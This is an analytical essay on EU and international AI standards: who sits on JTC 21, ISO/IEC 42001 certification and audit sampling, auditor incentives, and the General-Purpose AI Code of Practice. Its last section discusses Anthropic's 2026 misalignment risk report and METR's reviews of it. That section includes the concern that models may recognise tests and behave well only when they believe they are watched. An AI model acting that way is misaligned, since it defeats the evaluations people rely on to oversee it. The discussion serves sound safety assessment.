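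### Two counts of the same committee

Corporate Europe Observatory has argued since January 2025 that industry dominates the writing of the standards. It found that 56% of the experts on France's national AI committee, 50% on Britain's and 58% on the Netherlands' represented corporate interests, according to Euronews (2025). It also says large technology companies are overrepresented in JTC 21.

The European Commission (2025) initially conceded much of this, acknowledging in its reply to the group that industry "still represents the majority of participants". It added that JTC 21 had more than 200 registered experts, more than the campaigners had counted, and that no official breakdown existed yet.

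JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness sent a questionnaire that March. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission reported that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. The membership may have changed between the two counts, which also used different methods.

| | Corporate Europe Observatory | JTC 21's questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
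| Whom it covers | fewer people than the official register | experts in the working groups who answered |
| Who decides which interest an expert represents | the campaigners | the expert |
| What outsiders can check | a published report | a summary, since the full results require a login |

How consultants are classified could explain much of the disagreement. In a hypothetical committee of 100 people, 45 are company employees, 10 are self-employed consultants and 45 come from universities, authorities and civil society. Industry's share is 55% if the consultants count as corporate, but 45% if they call themselves independent. Corporate Europe Observatory has asked the Commission to make consultants name their clients, which would help show which description is more accurate.

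People who care about inclusiveness may be more likely to answer a questionnaire about it. Suppose 120 of 200 experts work for industry. If 40% of them reply, along with 70% of the other 80, the respondents will include 48 people from industry and 56 from elsewhere. Industry would appear to be a minority even though it has 60% of the seats. Without a published response rate, outsiders can't tell whether this happened.

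Even an accurate headcount would measure influence poorly, because some experts have far more paid time for the work than others. National bodies also make the final decisions, so the corporate shares in France, Britain and the Netherlands may matter more than the share in JTC 21. Liaison organisations such as ETUC, the European trade union confederation, can debate a draft but can't vote on it.

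Groups that speak for weaker interests do hold some useful positions. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. ETUC leads the task group on inclusiveness, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. The EU helps to fund their participation. On average, it gives ANEC €1.37 million a year and ETUC €366,000 a year for all their work on standards, including subjects other than AI.

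None of this shows whether industry controls the text. A better test would be to compare the drafts to see whose comments changed them, but only people with access to the committee's documents can do that.

### The case for industry, and the Ombudsman's decision

The Commission doesn't regard a large industry presence as a fault. Turning legal duties into technical specifications takes people who know how AI systems work, and many of them work for companies, which are also the main users of harmonised standards. If nobody from industry reviewed a logging requirement, the committee might demand records that no existing system can produce.

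Corporate Europe Observatory wants JTC 21 to follow rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replies that such rules would exclude anyone whose employer develops AI, and the committee would lose much of the expertise it needs.

That is a good argument against banning people with an interest, but a weak one for keeping their interests secret, because a company engineer could contribute just as much with the employer's name on a public list. CEN-CENELEC's code of conduct forbids participants to reveal who said something in a meeting, or that person's affiliation, without consent. This may help people to speak freely, but it also prevents outsiders from noticing that three national delegations include employees of the same company. The Commission says only that someone would have to assess the effect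 on CEN-CENELEC's business model before the membership or the committee's documents were published. That concern is reasonable for draft standards, since the two organisations' members sell the finished versions, but a list of employers would hardly reduce those sales.

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025, and she opened an inquiry that September. From the start, she recognised that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" about safety and fundamental rights as well as technical ones.

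The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. Her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) concludes that the Commission has taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and is working to involve civil society more. But she encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to push the standards bodies to be more open, and suggested how.

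The Ombudsman's finding concerns the Commission's conduct, because she investigates EU institutions and CEN and CENELEC are private organisations. Companies can outnumber everyone else in a working group even when the Commission behaves properly. The decision also doesn't show whether the standards will work, because the complaint wasn't about that.

### Officials who advise and then review

Seven Commission officials are registered as observers in JTC 21. They explain the Act, comment on drafts and warn the experts about problems that could prevent citation, but they don't write the standards. Five of them work in the AI Office unit that supervises how the Act is put into practice. The same unit provides some of the expertise for the final review, with another unit and the Commission's research centre.

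The Commission can use outside consultants to assess harmonised standards, but it decided to review the AI standards itself. It says that early involvement prevents the late rejections that were common when it relied on consultants. This is plausible, because experts who learn early that a clause is too vague have time to fix it. But an official who has spent two years helping to shape a draft may find it harder to see its flaws, as people who write safety cases often do. The Commission has also been urging JTC 21 to hurry, and a rejection would add to the delay it wants to end. A review by people who had never attended a JTC 21 meeting would be a useful second check.

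The reviewers use a checklist that CEN-CENELEC and the Commission had agreed for the consultants. Its criteria include the following:

- The requirements are consistent with EU law, without interpreting it or repeating it unsuitably.
- The wording is clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices.
- The tests are appropriate and reproducible, so that anyone can verify compliance objectively.
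- The requirements concern the design and properties of the product, and not the competence or resources of the company that makes it.

The last criterion is hard to reconcile with the first standard the Commission cited, EN 18286, which covers how a company manages its work. The enquiry draft has sections called "Resources" and "Competence". The checklist suits products such as toys and lifts better than organisations, but the Act itself requires developers to have a quality management system, so the Commission could hardly reject a standard for describing one. It must have treated this criterion as guidance rather than a strict rule.

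### Can a test detect discrimination?

The other criteria work well for many physical hazards. Two laboratories can each pull an eye off a teddy bear, measure the force and compare it with a limit. Reproducible tests are harder to write for the fundamental rights that the Act also aims to protect, such as freedom from discrimination.

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for jobs through recruitment software, and that more of the men have the necessary qualification.

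| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qualified applicants | 500 | 300 |
| Qualified applicants on the shortlist | 400 (80%) | 240 (80%) |
| Unqualified applicants on the shortlist | 50 (10%) | 70 (10%) |
| All applicants on the shortlist | 450 (45%) | 310 (31%) |

The software treats equally qualified men and women alike, so it passes a test that compares error rates. It fails a test based on the American four-fifths rule, because women's chance of reaching the shortlist is 69% of men's. Both tests are reproducible, but their results can't show which test the law requires.

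A committee could choose one of the tests and set a limit, which would leave no room for arbitrary choices. But it would then be interpreting equality law, contrary to the checklist. If it instead asked developers to keep differences between groups "appropriate", it would leave the interpretation to them. The criteria that standards be clearly worded and not interpret the law therefore conflict whenever applying the law requires judgement.

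European equality law often requires judgments that measurement alone can't settle. In 2017 the Court of Justice considered a Greek rule that applicants to the police academy had to be at least 1.70 metres tall. The rule was easy to apply consistently, but it excluded far more women than men, and the Court held that it was unlawful unless it was appropriate and necessary for the work. The judges noted that some police duties don't demand much physical strength, and that the academy could test for strength directly. A laboratory could have measured how many women the rule excluded, but not whether the police needed it.

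*The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* argues that technical standards can't certify compliance with fundamental rights, because violations depend too much on context and only a court can determine whether one has occurred. In *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), the consumer organisation BEUC calls for EU law to bar the use of standards to define fundamental rights or ethical values.

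A defender of the standards could answer that courts mostly act after someone has been harmed and can afford to sue. A rejected applicant may never learn that software made the decision. If JTC 21 wrote nothing about discrimination, each developer would have to choose its own test, and some would choose whichever one their software passed. The presumption of conformity applies only to the AI Act, so an applicant could still sue an employer under equality law.

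This reply justifies standards on how to look for discrimination, but not a threshold below which discrimination is presumed absent. A standard could require developers to calculate both figures in the table, record where the data came from and explain any large difference. Assessors could check objectively whether a developer had done so, and a court or an equality body could then use the results. Someone would still have to judge the explanation, and under self-assessment that would at first be the developer.

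JTC 21 seems to be taking a similar approach, at least in part. The enquiry draft of EN 18286 requires developers to address risks to fundamental rights and has an annex on consulting the people a system may affect. However, the annex is "informative", so a developer can conform without following it. For more about the rights themselves, the draft refers readers to the planned risk management standard, which was then a working draft and was still unfinished in October 2026.

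## What certifying a company's AI management system shows

Before EN 18286, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 (December 2023), which also covers how a company should manage its AI. As a management system standard, it sets requirements for how an organisation plans, runs and reviews its work, not for how well its products perform. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) reproduces the text unchanged.

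Suppose a company sells a fall detector for elderly people who live alone. A camera watches the room, and an AI model calls for help if the person falls. To conform to ISO/IEC 42001, the company has to set up a system with these parts:

1. Top managers write an AI policy, in which they commit to meeting applicable requirements and to continual improvement.
2. They decide who must make sure that the system conforms to the standard, and who reports to them on how it performs.
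3. The company sets criteria for telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. It then assesses how likely each risk is and what it would mean for the company, for individuals and for society. It also considers foreseeable misuse, such as a relative using the camera to spy.
4. It chooses controls, which are measures that change or maintain a risk. An annex lists 38 of them, such as keeping event logs and giving staff a way to report concerns. The company can leave some out if it records why.
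5. Internal auditors check at planned intervals whether people follow the system.
6. Top managers review the results and decide what to improve.

When something goes wrong, the company must deal with the consequences, look for the cause and check whether the same thing could happen elsewhere. For example, if a fall detector missed a woman who fell behind her sofa, engineers should also test whether it detects falls behind beds and tables.

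The standard lets each company choose how to assess risks. One company might rate each hazard in a table, as carmakers do, while another might discuss a short list of concerns once a quarter. Either could conform if its method gives consistent and valid results, which the standard requires but doesn't explain how to achieve.

### From application to certificate

A company can announce that it conforms, but customers often want an independent certifier to confirm it. Accreditation bodies assess the certifiers against ISO/IEC 17021-1, which applies to certifiers of every kind of management system, and can also use ISO/IEC 42006, which adds rules for AI. The Estonian standards body, EVS, announced the newer standard in *New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems* (2025). For example, Schellman, which is accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board, certified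 the AI developer Anthropic in January 2025. Certifiers can also work without accreditation, so a careful buyer checks whether the certifier is accredited and by whom.

The fall detector company would first apply to a certifier, which can decline. If the certifier accepts, it works out what expertise the audit team needs. ISO/IEC's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), the final draft of ISO/IEC 42006, defines this expertise by the type of AI (here, computer vision), by its use (here, healthcare) or by both. No single auditor needs all of the required expertise, as long as the team as a whole has it.

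The certifier then decides how long to spend on the audit. For AI, the calculation starts from the number of people who work on the AI systems over the systems' lifetime, with adjustments for other factors. The time may still be tight. In a list of questions and answers from European Accreditation (2018), someone observes that certifiers of management systems allow time for writing the report but not for preparing the audit team, which has to prepare in its own time. For an AI audit, that preparation could include reading up on computer vision.

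The audit has two stages. In the first, the auditors read the company's documents and judge whether it is ready. In the second, they interview staff and examine records to see whether people do what the documents describe. The company must fix any major failure before it gets the certificate, and someone other than the auditors makes the final decision. Slides from the accreditation body IAS (2021) set out a three-year cycle after certification, with smaller surveillance audits in the first two years and a full recertification audit in the third.

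Auditors see only a sample of the records. Suppose the company has 200 files on changes to its AI, and in 10 of them the engineers skipped the risk assessment. An auditor who picks 12 files at random will miss all 10 with a probability of

C(190, 12) / C(200, 12) ≈ 0.53

So more often than not, the auditor would find nothing wrong. That may be acceptable for a failure that affects one file in 20, but one of those 10 changes could make the detector ignore people in wheelchairs.

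The company also decides how much of its work the certificate covers. It could include the division that makes fall detectors and leave out the one that makes a medical chatbot. A hurried customer might see the company's name on the certificate and assume it covers both.

According to a 2014 draft of ISO/IEC 17021-1, certification shows that a management system conforms to the requirements, works in practice and "is capable of consistently achieving its stated policy and objectives", which are the company's own. The published rules forbid companies to put the certification mark on a product, because buyers might think that someone had tested it. Product certification is a separate procedure under a different standard.

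### Two fall detectors, two certificates

Suppose two companies make fall detectors. Company A will accept missing at most one fall in 100, and Company B one in 10. Company B's managers reason that most of their customers used to rely on an alarm button worn round the neck, which they often forgot to put on. That is a respectable argument under ISO/IEC 42001, whose guidance recommends considering how well existing methods without AI perform.

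| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Highest share of missed falls it accepts | 1% | 10% |
| Share its detector misses in tests | 0.8% | 8% |
| Does the detector meet the company's own limit? | yes | yes |
| Missed falls per 1,000, if homes resemble the tests | 8 | 80 |

Both companies wrote down their criteria, tested their detectors and had their managers approve the remaining risk. They can therefore get the same certificate, even though B's customers are ten times as likely to be left on the floor without help.

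A strict limit can count against the company that sets it. If A's next version misses 2% of falls, it breaks A's own limit. An auditor who finds that A sold it anyway, without reviewing the limit or dealing with the problem, should record a failure to conform, even though B's detector passes while missing four times as many falls.

B must commit to obeying the law and assess what a missed fall would mean for the person concerned. The auditor could object if nobody at B had considered that a customer might lie undiscovered until the next day. But if B's managers considered this and still chose 10%, the standard contains no figure that would prove them wrong. The American standards agency NIST has matched its AI risk framework to ISO/IEC 42001 clause by clause, and it links the clauses on risk to the organisation's own "risk tolerance".

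A defender of the standard could fairly reply that no single limit would suit both a fall detector and a program that recommends films. The standard also requires a certified company to have written risk criteria and a list of its controls, which buyers can ask to see. A care home would learn much more about the difference between the two companies by asking for their criteria and test results than by asking whether they were certified.

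### Why the Commission wanted a different standard

Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a quality management system. JTC 21 could have saved time by adopting ISO/IEC 42001 for this purpose, but the European Commission judged it unsuitable, and the committee wrote EN 18286 instead. The Commission gave the Ombudsman two reasons: the standard and the Act are based on different understandings of risk, and their management systems have different overall objectives.

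ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", which can be good or bad. The chance that the fall detector will sell better than expected is a risk in this sense, and so is the chance that it will miss a fall. The enquiry draft of EN 18286, which iTeh Standards reproduces in part, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Harm includes interference with fundamental rights, such as the privacy of a person filmed at home. The probability depends partly on how often people are exposed to the hazard and whether they can avoid it, two factors much like the exposure and controllability ratings for cars.

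The objectives differ in a similar way. ISO/IEC 42001 is meant to help an organisation use or provide AI responsibly "in pursuing its objectives". Under the draft of EN 18286, the purpose is to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and "quality" means compliance with the AI Act. The difference shows in how each text tells a company to work out which requirements it has to meet:

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | Enquiry draft of EN 18286 |
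|---|---|---|
| Whose requirements count | those of any party the company considers relevant, such as customers or regulators | those of legislators |
| What the company must do | find out what these parties require and decide which requirements its management system will address | identify the regulatory requirements that its AI systems must meet at any point in their life, and review them systematically |
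| What it does with the result | takes the requirements into account when setting the boundaries of the system | builds them into a strategy for complying with the law |

Suppose a customer's daughter wants the detector to raise the alarm within 30 seconds. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the company should find out what families want but may decide not to act on it. Under the draft of EN 18286, it needn't ask about her wishes unless the law protects them, because the draft deliberately leaves customers' expectations out of its definition of quality. The draft is stricter about legal requirements, however, and the company must include the Act's requirement for appropriate accuracy in its plans.

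The Commission's first reason is slightly weaker than it looks, because a note in ISO/IEC 42001 lets a company adopt its own sector's definition of risk, including the one safety engineers use. A maker of fall detectors could run a single system that satisfied both ISO/IEC 42001 and the draft of EN 18286, which has an annex showing how the two correspond. But a harmonised standard gives every company that follows it a presumption of conformity, so the Commission couldn't limit that presumption to companies that had used the note.

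EN 18286 might make it harder for Company B to sell a detector that misses 8% of falls. B would need a strategy for meeting the AI Act's requirements on accuracy and risk, and a regulator could argue that missing 8% isn't good enough when a competitor misses only 0.8%. B would also have to monitor its detectors after sale and report serious incidents. EVS's *EN 18286 supporting compliance with the AI Act* (2026) presents the standard as a clearer way to show conformity with the Act, especially Article 17.

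But EN 18286 doesn't set a limit for missed falls either. It refers companies to other standards for the technical requirements, or lets them choose their own solution. The draft uses fall detectors as an example of a product whose maker might develop its own method. Until JTC 21 finishes the related standards, companies can follow the procedure in EN 18286 but have to work out much of its technical content themselves.

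### Did older certificates make anyone safer?

ISO/IEC 42001 is too new for there to be good evidence about its results. A company certified in early 2024 won't finish its first three-year certification cycle until early 2027, and no published study seems to compare the harm caused by certified AI companies with the harm caused by similar uncertified ones. The best evidence comes from older management standards.

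If certified factories have fewer injuries than others, it may be because safer factories are more likely to seek a certificate, perhaps because they have to change less to get one. The work of getting certified may also make factories safer. In either case, a buyer choosing between two factories can use the certificate as a guide. But a government that wants to make certification compulsory needs the work of getting certified to make factories safer, because a certificate can't be used to identify the safer factories once they all have one.

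Researchers can separate the two by comparing changes over time. Suppose a group of factories had 4 injuries a year per 100 workers before certification and 3 afterwards, while similar uncertified factories went from 4 to 3.75 over the same period. The estimated effect is

(3 − 4) − (3.75 − 4) = −0.75

By this estimate, certification prevented 0.75 injuries a year per 100 workers, or 20% of the 3.75 that would otherwise have happened. The estimate is right only if injury rates in the two groups would have changed in the same way without certification.

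David Levine and Michael Toffel (2010) used this approach in *Quality Management and Job Quality* to study ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management. They compared companies in California that adopted the standard with similar companies that didn't, in a matched sample of nearly 1,000. The adopters were much more likely to stay in business, and the survivors' sales, workforces and wages grew faster. Injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries didn't. The small effect on injuries is unsurprising because ISO 9001 isn't a safety standard, but the results suggest that a company can become better organised and more successful without becoming much safer.

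Kala Viswanathan, Matthew Johnson and Toffel (2024) studied a standard that is designed for safety, OHSAS 18001, which ISO 45001 has since replaced. In *Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?*, they combined records from several of the world's largest certifiers with Bureau of Labor Statistics injury data for individual American workplaces. Safer workplaces were more likely to get certified, and certification then reduced injuries and illnesses by about 20%. Cases that forced a worker to change jobs or take on lighter duties fell by 24%.

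An effect of this size is impressive for a standard that consists mostly of procedures, and it is the best evidence against dismissing management standards as paperwork. Some doubt remains because the certificates were not assigned at random. A new factory manager who cared about safety might have both applied for the certificate and replaced the dangerous machines. Employers also record the injuries themselves, and certification could change how carefully they do it. If they recorded more of the injuries that occurred, the data would understate the improvement. Pressure to look good could instead lead them to leave injuries out, which would exaggerate it.

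Safer companies don't always join first, either. Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) studied Responsible Care, an environmental and safety programme that the American chemical industry set up for itself. Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to join, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. The programme had no outside audits and no real penalties at the time. Audits may therefore be part of why OHSAS 18001 did better, though the two programmes differ in many other ways.

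### From factories to algorithms

The older evidence gives some reason for optimism about AI. ISO/IEC 42001 has the same basic structure and cycle of planning, checking and correcting as ISO 9001 and ISO 45001. If a factory prevents injuries by investigating each accident and fixing its cause, a fall detector company could prevent missed falls in the same way.

But a factory manager usually finds out when a worker breaks an arm, and the company pays for it through insurance premiums and lost work. An AI company often doesn't find out about the harm it causes. A family may never learn that the detector picked up a fall but didn't report it, and if nobody tells the company's managers about the mistake, they can't correct it. ISO/IEC 42001 requires monitoring and lists a control that gives outsiders a way to report harm, but they can only report harm they notice.

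OHSAS 18001 also has a fixed aim: to protect workers. Under ISO/IEC 42001, companies choose their own objectives, so one might use its management system to reduce missed falls and another to reduce false alarms, which annoy customers and cost money. A study that averaged the two companies' results might find no effect on missed falls, even if both systems worked as their managers intended.

AI systems also change faster than most factory processes. A company might replace its model four times between two surveillance audits. The certificate would stay valid because it covers the procedure for changing models. But if a new model made the detector worse, the auditors might not see the records for months.

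The OHSAS result may not apply to rare disasters. In March 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people. An independent panel led by former US Secretary of State James Baker concluded in 2007 that BP had mistaken falling rates of personal injury for a sign that it was controlling the risk of major accidents. Injury rates count events such as sprained ankles and don't measure hazards such as the pressure in a distillation tower. Similarly, a company could reduce the everyday errors of its AI while missing a flaw that disables every detector on the same night.

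Researchers could study the effects of ISO/IEC 42001 directly if certifiers helped them. When more companies apply than a certifier can handle, it could choose at random which ones to audit first and let researchers compare them with those still waiting. The researchers would also need comparable records of harm, which barely exist for AI. SC 42 is developing ISO/IEC 25870, a standard for what information AI incident reports should contain.

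### Paying the examiner

The fall detector company chooses and pays its certifier. If the auditors are too strict, the company can hire a different one next time. ISO and IEC acknowledge in ISO/IEC 17021 that the client's payment is a potential threat to impartiality.

The existing safeguards mostly address conflicts of interest other than the fee. Under the final draft of ISO/IEC 42006, certifiers can't advise their clients on AI, data protection, information security or risk management. They can't carry out a client's internal audits under any name. They may teach public courses, but only with general information. These rules are sensible because auditors who helped design a system would be checking their own work.

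Accreditation bodies also examine certifiers' finances, though they rarely forbid much. The Italian accreditation body Accredia (2016) recommends that when a certifier has only a few clients and can't afford to lose one, assessors should examine more of its files and look at its accounts. They may accept the situation if the certifier manages the risk. The certifier Bureau Veritas says it takes a similar approach by reviewing its own sources of income for threats to impartiality, and it recognises that auditors can become too familiar with a client. But a certifier that reviews its own dependence on fees has an obvious incentive to find no problem.

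There is good evidence that who pays for an audit affects its results. Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill (2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of factories that supply global brands. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when they had inspected the factory before or their team had less training or experience.

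An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides stronger evidence, because the researchers randomly assigned industrial plants to different kinds of audit. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) studied 473 plants that had to pay for audits of their pollution. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates. Independent measurements showed that 59% did.

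For about half the plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate reports. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit, and the plants responded by polluting less. Since the researchers made all the changes together, the experiment doesn't show how much each one contributed.

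Certification of AI management systems could adopt some of these changes. Companies could pay into a common fund, and an accreditation body could assign the auditors. But Gujarat's plants had to be audited, whereas certification to ISO/IEC 42001 is voluntary. Companies that disliked the new system could use an unaccredited certifier or give up the certificate. The reform would work best where a law or a large customer requires an accredited audit. It would do little for the AI Act's quality management requirement, because most providers of high-risk systems can assess their own compliance.

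Parts of an AI audit would also be harder to repeat than the chimney readings in Gujarat, where a second technician could measure the same chimney. If two auditors disagree about whether a company's risk assessment is adequate, one may be under commercial pressure, or both may be honest and see it differently, like the experts who rated the driverless pod. Other parts are as easy to repeat as a chimney reading. A second auditor could pull another 12 files from the same 200 and look for missing risk assessments. Someone could also stage 100 falls in front of the detector and count the alarms, although certification to ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't require this.

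## Standards for general-purpose AI models

Developers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots and coding agents, can't test for catastrophic harm by staging it, the way the maker of a fall detector can stage 100 falls and count the alarms. Specialists disagree about what to measure instead. The EU AI Act nevertheless gave these developers legal duties from August 2025. The EU needed a document explaining how to meet those duties before a standards committee could finish one, so it arranged for a different kind of text, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice.

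The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, whose misuse or failure could do harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents, but the Act doesn't say which tests to run or how much risk is too much.

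### Nine months and no ballot

The European Commission appointed independent experts in autumn 2024 to chair four working groups. One dealt with transparency and copyright. According to the Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the other three dealt with assessing systemic risk, reducing it by technical means and governing it. Nine chairs and vice-chairs led the drafting of the safety chapter, among them the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marta Ziosi, a co-author of the interview study of AI standards experts cited in earlier sections.

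About a thousand participants from companies, universities, civil society and elsewhere could comment on three drafts of the code of practice. The Commission published the final text on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the Act's deadline. The process was slow for such a code but much faster than that of JTC 21, the European standards committee on AI.

The chairs could move quickly because they didn't need consensus. They read the comments and decided what to change, and a participant who still objected couldn't vote the draft down or appeal. No company could win by holding out until the others gave up, the way a company can in Farrell and Simcoe's model. But nobody had to show that opposition had ended, so the Code isn't a standard in the sense ISO and IEC use. The chairs and vice-chairs wrote of "difficult trade-offs" in a statement that appears in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*.

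Developers came closest to voting on the Code of Practice when they decided whether to sign it. In summer 2025 Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers who refuse still have legal duties but may demonstrate compliance in other ways. Signing also carries less legal weight than following a harmonised standard, which brings a presumption of conformity. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) states that following it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance".

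### What a developer promises

Under the safety chapter, a developer first writes a framework describing how it will manage systemic risks. The developer must always consider four of these risks. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, lists them as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

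For each risk, the developer tests the model, works out how harm could occur, and estimates its probability and severity. The estimate can be a range of percentages or a word such as "moderate". The developer also divides the risk into tiers based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. The chapter doesn't set the line for companies, but each has to justify where it draws its own. One company could draw it at a model that breaks into a small firm's network in tests, and another at a model that breaks into a bank's.

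The developer may go ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable after adding a safety margin for problems such as tests that fail to reveal everything the model can do. It must then send a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The report gives the reasons for going ahead, the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test.

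After release, the developer must give independent evaluators free access to the model, normally including the version with the fewest safeguards. The developer usually can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. If the model contributes to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, the developer must report this within two days of learning of it. The deadline is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

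These promises are demanding, but many of them depend on what "appropriate" and "state of the art" mean. The glossary defines "best practice" as whatever is "accepted amongst providers" of these models as the best way to assess and reduce risk. The drafters avoided setting a fixed test that would soon be out of date, but their approach lets the regulated companies help define good practice.

### A clause from older industries

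Commitment 8, on who is responsible for risk inside the company, has more precise content. It separates four jobs and describes an arrangement that a large developer can adopt to meet the requirement:

| Job | Who could do it | What the person or group does |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | a risk committee of the board | supervises how the company manages systemic risk |
| Ownership | the heads of research and product | manage the risks that their own work creates |
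| Support and monitoring | a chief risk officer who doesn't run research or products | assesses the risks and checks how others manage them |
| Assurance | the head of internal audit, with outside auditors where appropriate | tells the board whether the rest is adequate |

Banks have long used a similar division, which auditors call the "three lines" model. Suppose the head of research wants to release a model before a rival does. A risk officer who is responsible for neither research nor sales has less reason to accept a flattering test result, and the auditor can tell the board if the head of research ignored the risk officer's warning. The company must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and must not retaliate against employees who report risks to the authorities.

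Experts could borrow this clause because companies in every industry have managers and deadlines. But 15 months after the Code came out, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), which analyses how to interpret the commitment. It focuses on the division of responsibilities because that part most needs clarification. It also relates the measures to best practice in other safety-critical industries and gives developers a checklist.

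An assessor can check whether a company has a chief risk officer much more easily than whether that officer's judgements are right. A bank's risk officer can compare forecasts of unpaid loans with years of repayment records, yet banks still badly misjudged mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis. Nobody has comparable records for an AI that escapes human control. The clause usefully improves the chance that someone inside the company will raise a doubt, but it can't provide the measurement needed to settle it.

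### Few formal standards to lean on

The Code lets signatories rely on international standards that cover its provisions, but formal bodies have so far produced few that address systemic risk. The standards the Commission requested from CEN and CENELEC concern high-risk systems, such as recruitment software. Developers can use ISO/IEC 42001, which helps with commitments such as Commitment 8 but doesn't specify how to test a model for dangerous abilities.

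Faster organisations work alongside these committees. The US standards institute NIST houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. Britain's AI Security Institute has no regulation to enforce, but it has hired experts from leading developers. The Code lets the AI Office endorse the international network of such institutes as a source of information about risks. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, where companies can compare their safety practices.

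Government institutes and company groups can publish guidance without a three-year project or a vote by national bodies, so this route may suit detailed tests, which go out of date quickly. But a government institute answers to one government and a company group answers to its members. Neither gives consumers or smaller countries the say they have, at least formally, in ISO.

### Two assessors, one verdict

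Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, shows how much the measurement still needs to improve. The report is structured much like a safety case. Its section on misalignment, which means an AI acting on aims its developers didn't intend, defends eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that they are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed, and that safeguards would probably limit much of the harm from other kinds of misalignment. The section also includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own AI, which is a questionable choice because the argument is about whether Claude can be trusted.

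Anthropic rated the overall risk "low", up from "very low" in its previous report, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists.

Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may notice they are being tested more often than it believes. If a model behaves well in 3,000 tests, a developer can ordinarily be 95% confident that it misbehaves in at most 0.1% of such situations. But if the model recognises 95% of the tests and always behaves well when it does, only the other 150 provide evidence of how it behaves when it thinks nobody is checking. Those 150 good results support a limit of about 2%, which is 20 times higher. In practice, the developer doesn't know which tests the model recognised, or how many.

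In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that the risk was low. Their best guess in October was also that it was low, but mainly because they thought the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

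Invented figures for two assessors show how much can hide behind the same verdict. Each multiplies three probabilities:

| | Assessor A | Assessor B |
|---|---|---|
| The model is seriously misaligned | 2% | 20% |
| A misaligned model could cause a catastrophe | 50% | 1% |
| The safeguards fail to stop it | 10% | 50% |
| **Risk today** | **0.1%** | **0.1%** |
| **Risk once both put the second figure at 50%** | **0.1%** | **5%** |

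The two agree exactly about today's model but differ by a factor of 50 about a more capable one. Anthropic's actual argument also relies partly on the model's limited abilities, so it differs less from METR's than these figures suggest. Still, METR's main reason for reassurance weakens as models become more capable. A standard requiring only that risk be "low" would have satisfied both assessors in August, but it would not have settled how to assess the next model.

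METR's agreement is also weaker support than it looks. Jurkovic and colleagues worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so any error in the data could have misled both sides. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR kept its conclusions. However, examples missing from the public version made the reviewers think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so someone who read only the public report could have been more reassured than the reviewers were.

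There was a similar case in May, when METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February claim that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR agreed, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. Other evidence persuaded it, including its own tests of the model. METR criticised a survey cited in the report, about how people used the model, for its small sample and coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

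By August, Anthropic had updated its threshold for automated AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A threshold, whether a number or a description, can seem clear in a standard and still leave careful people unsure whether a model has crossed it.

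### Set a floor now

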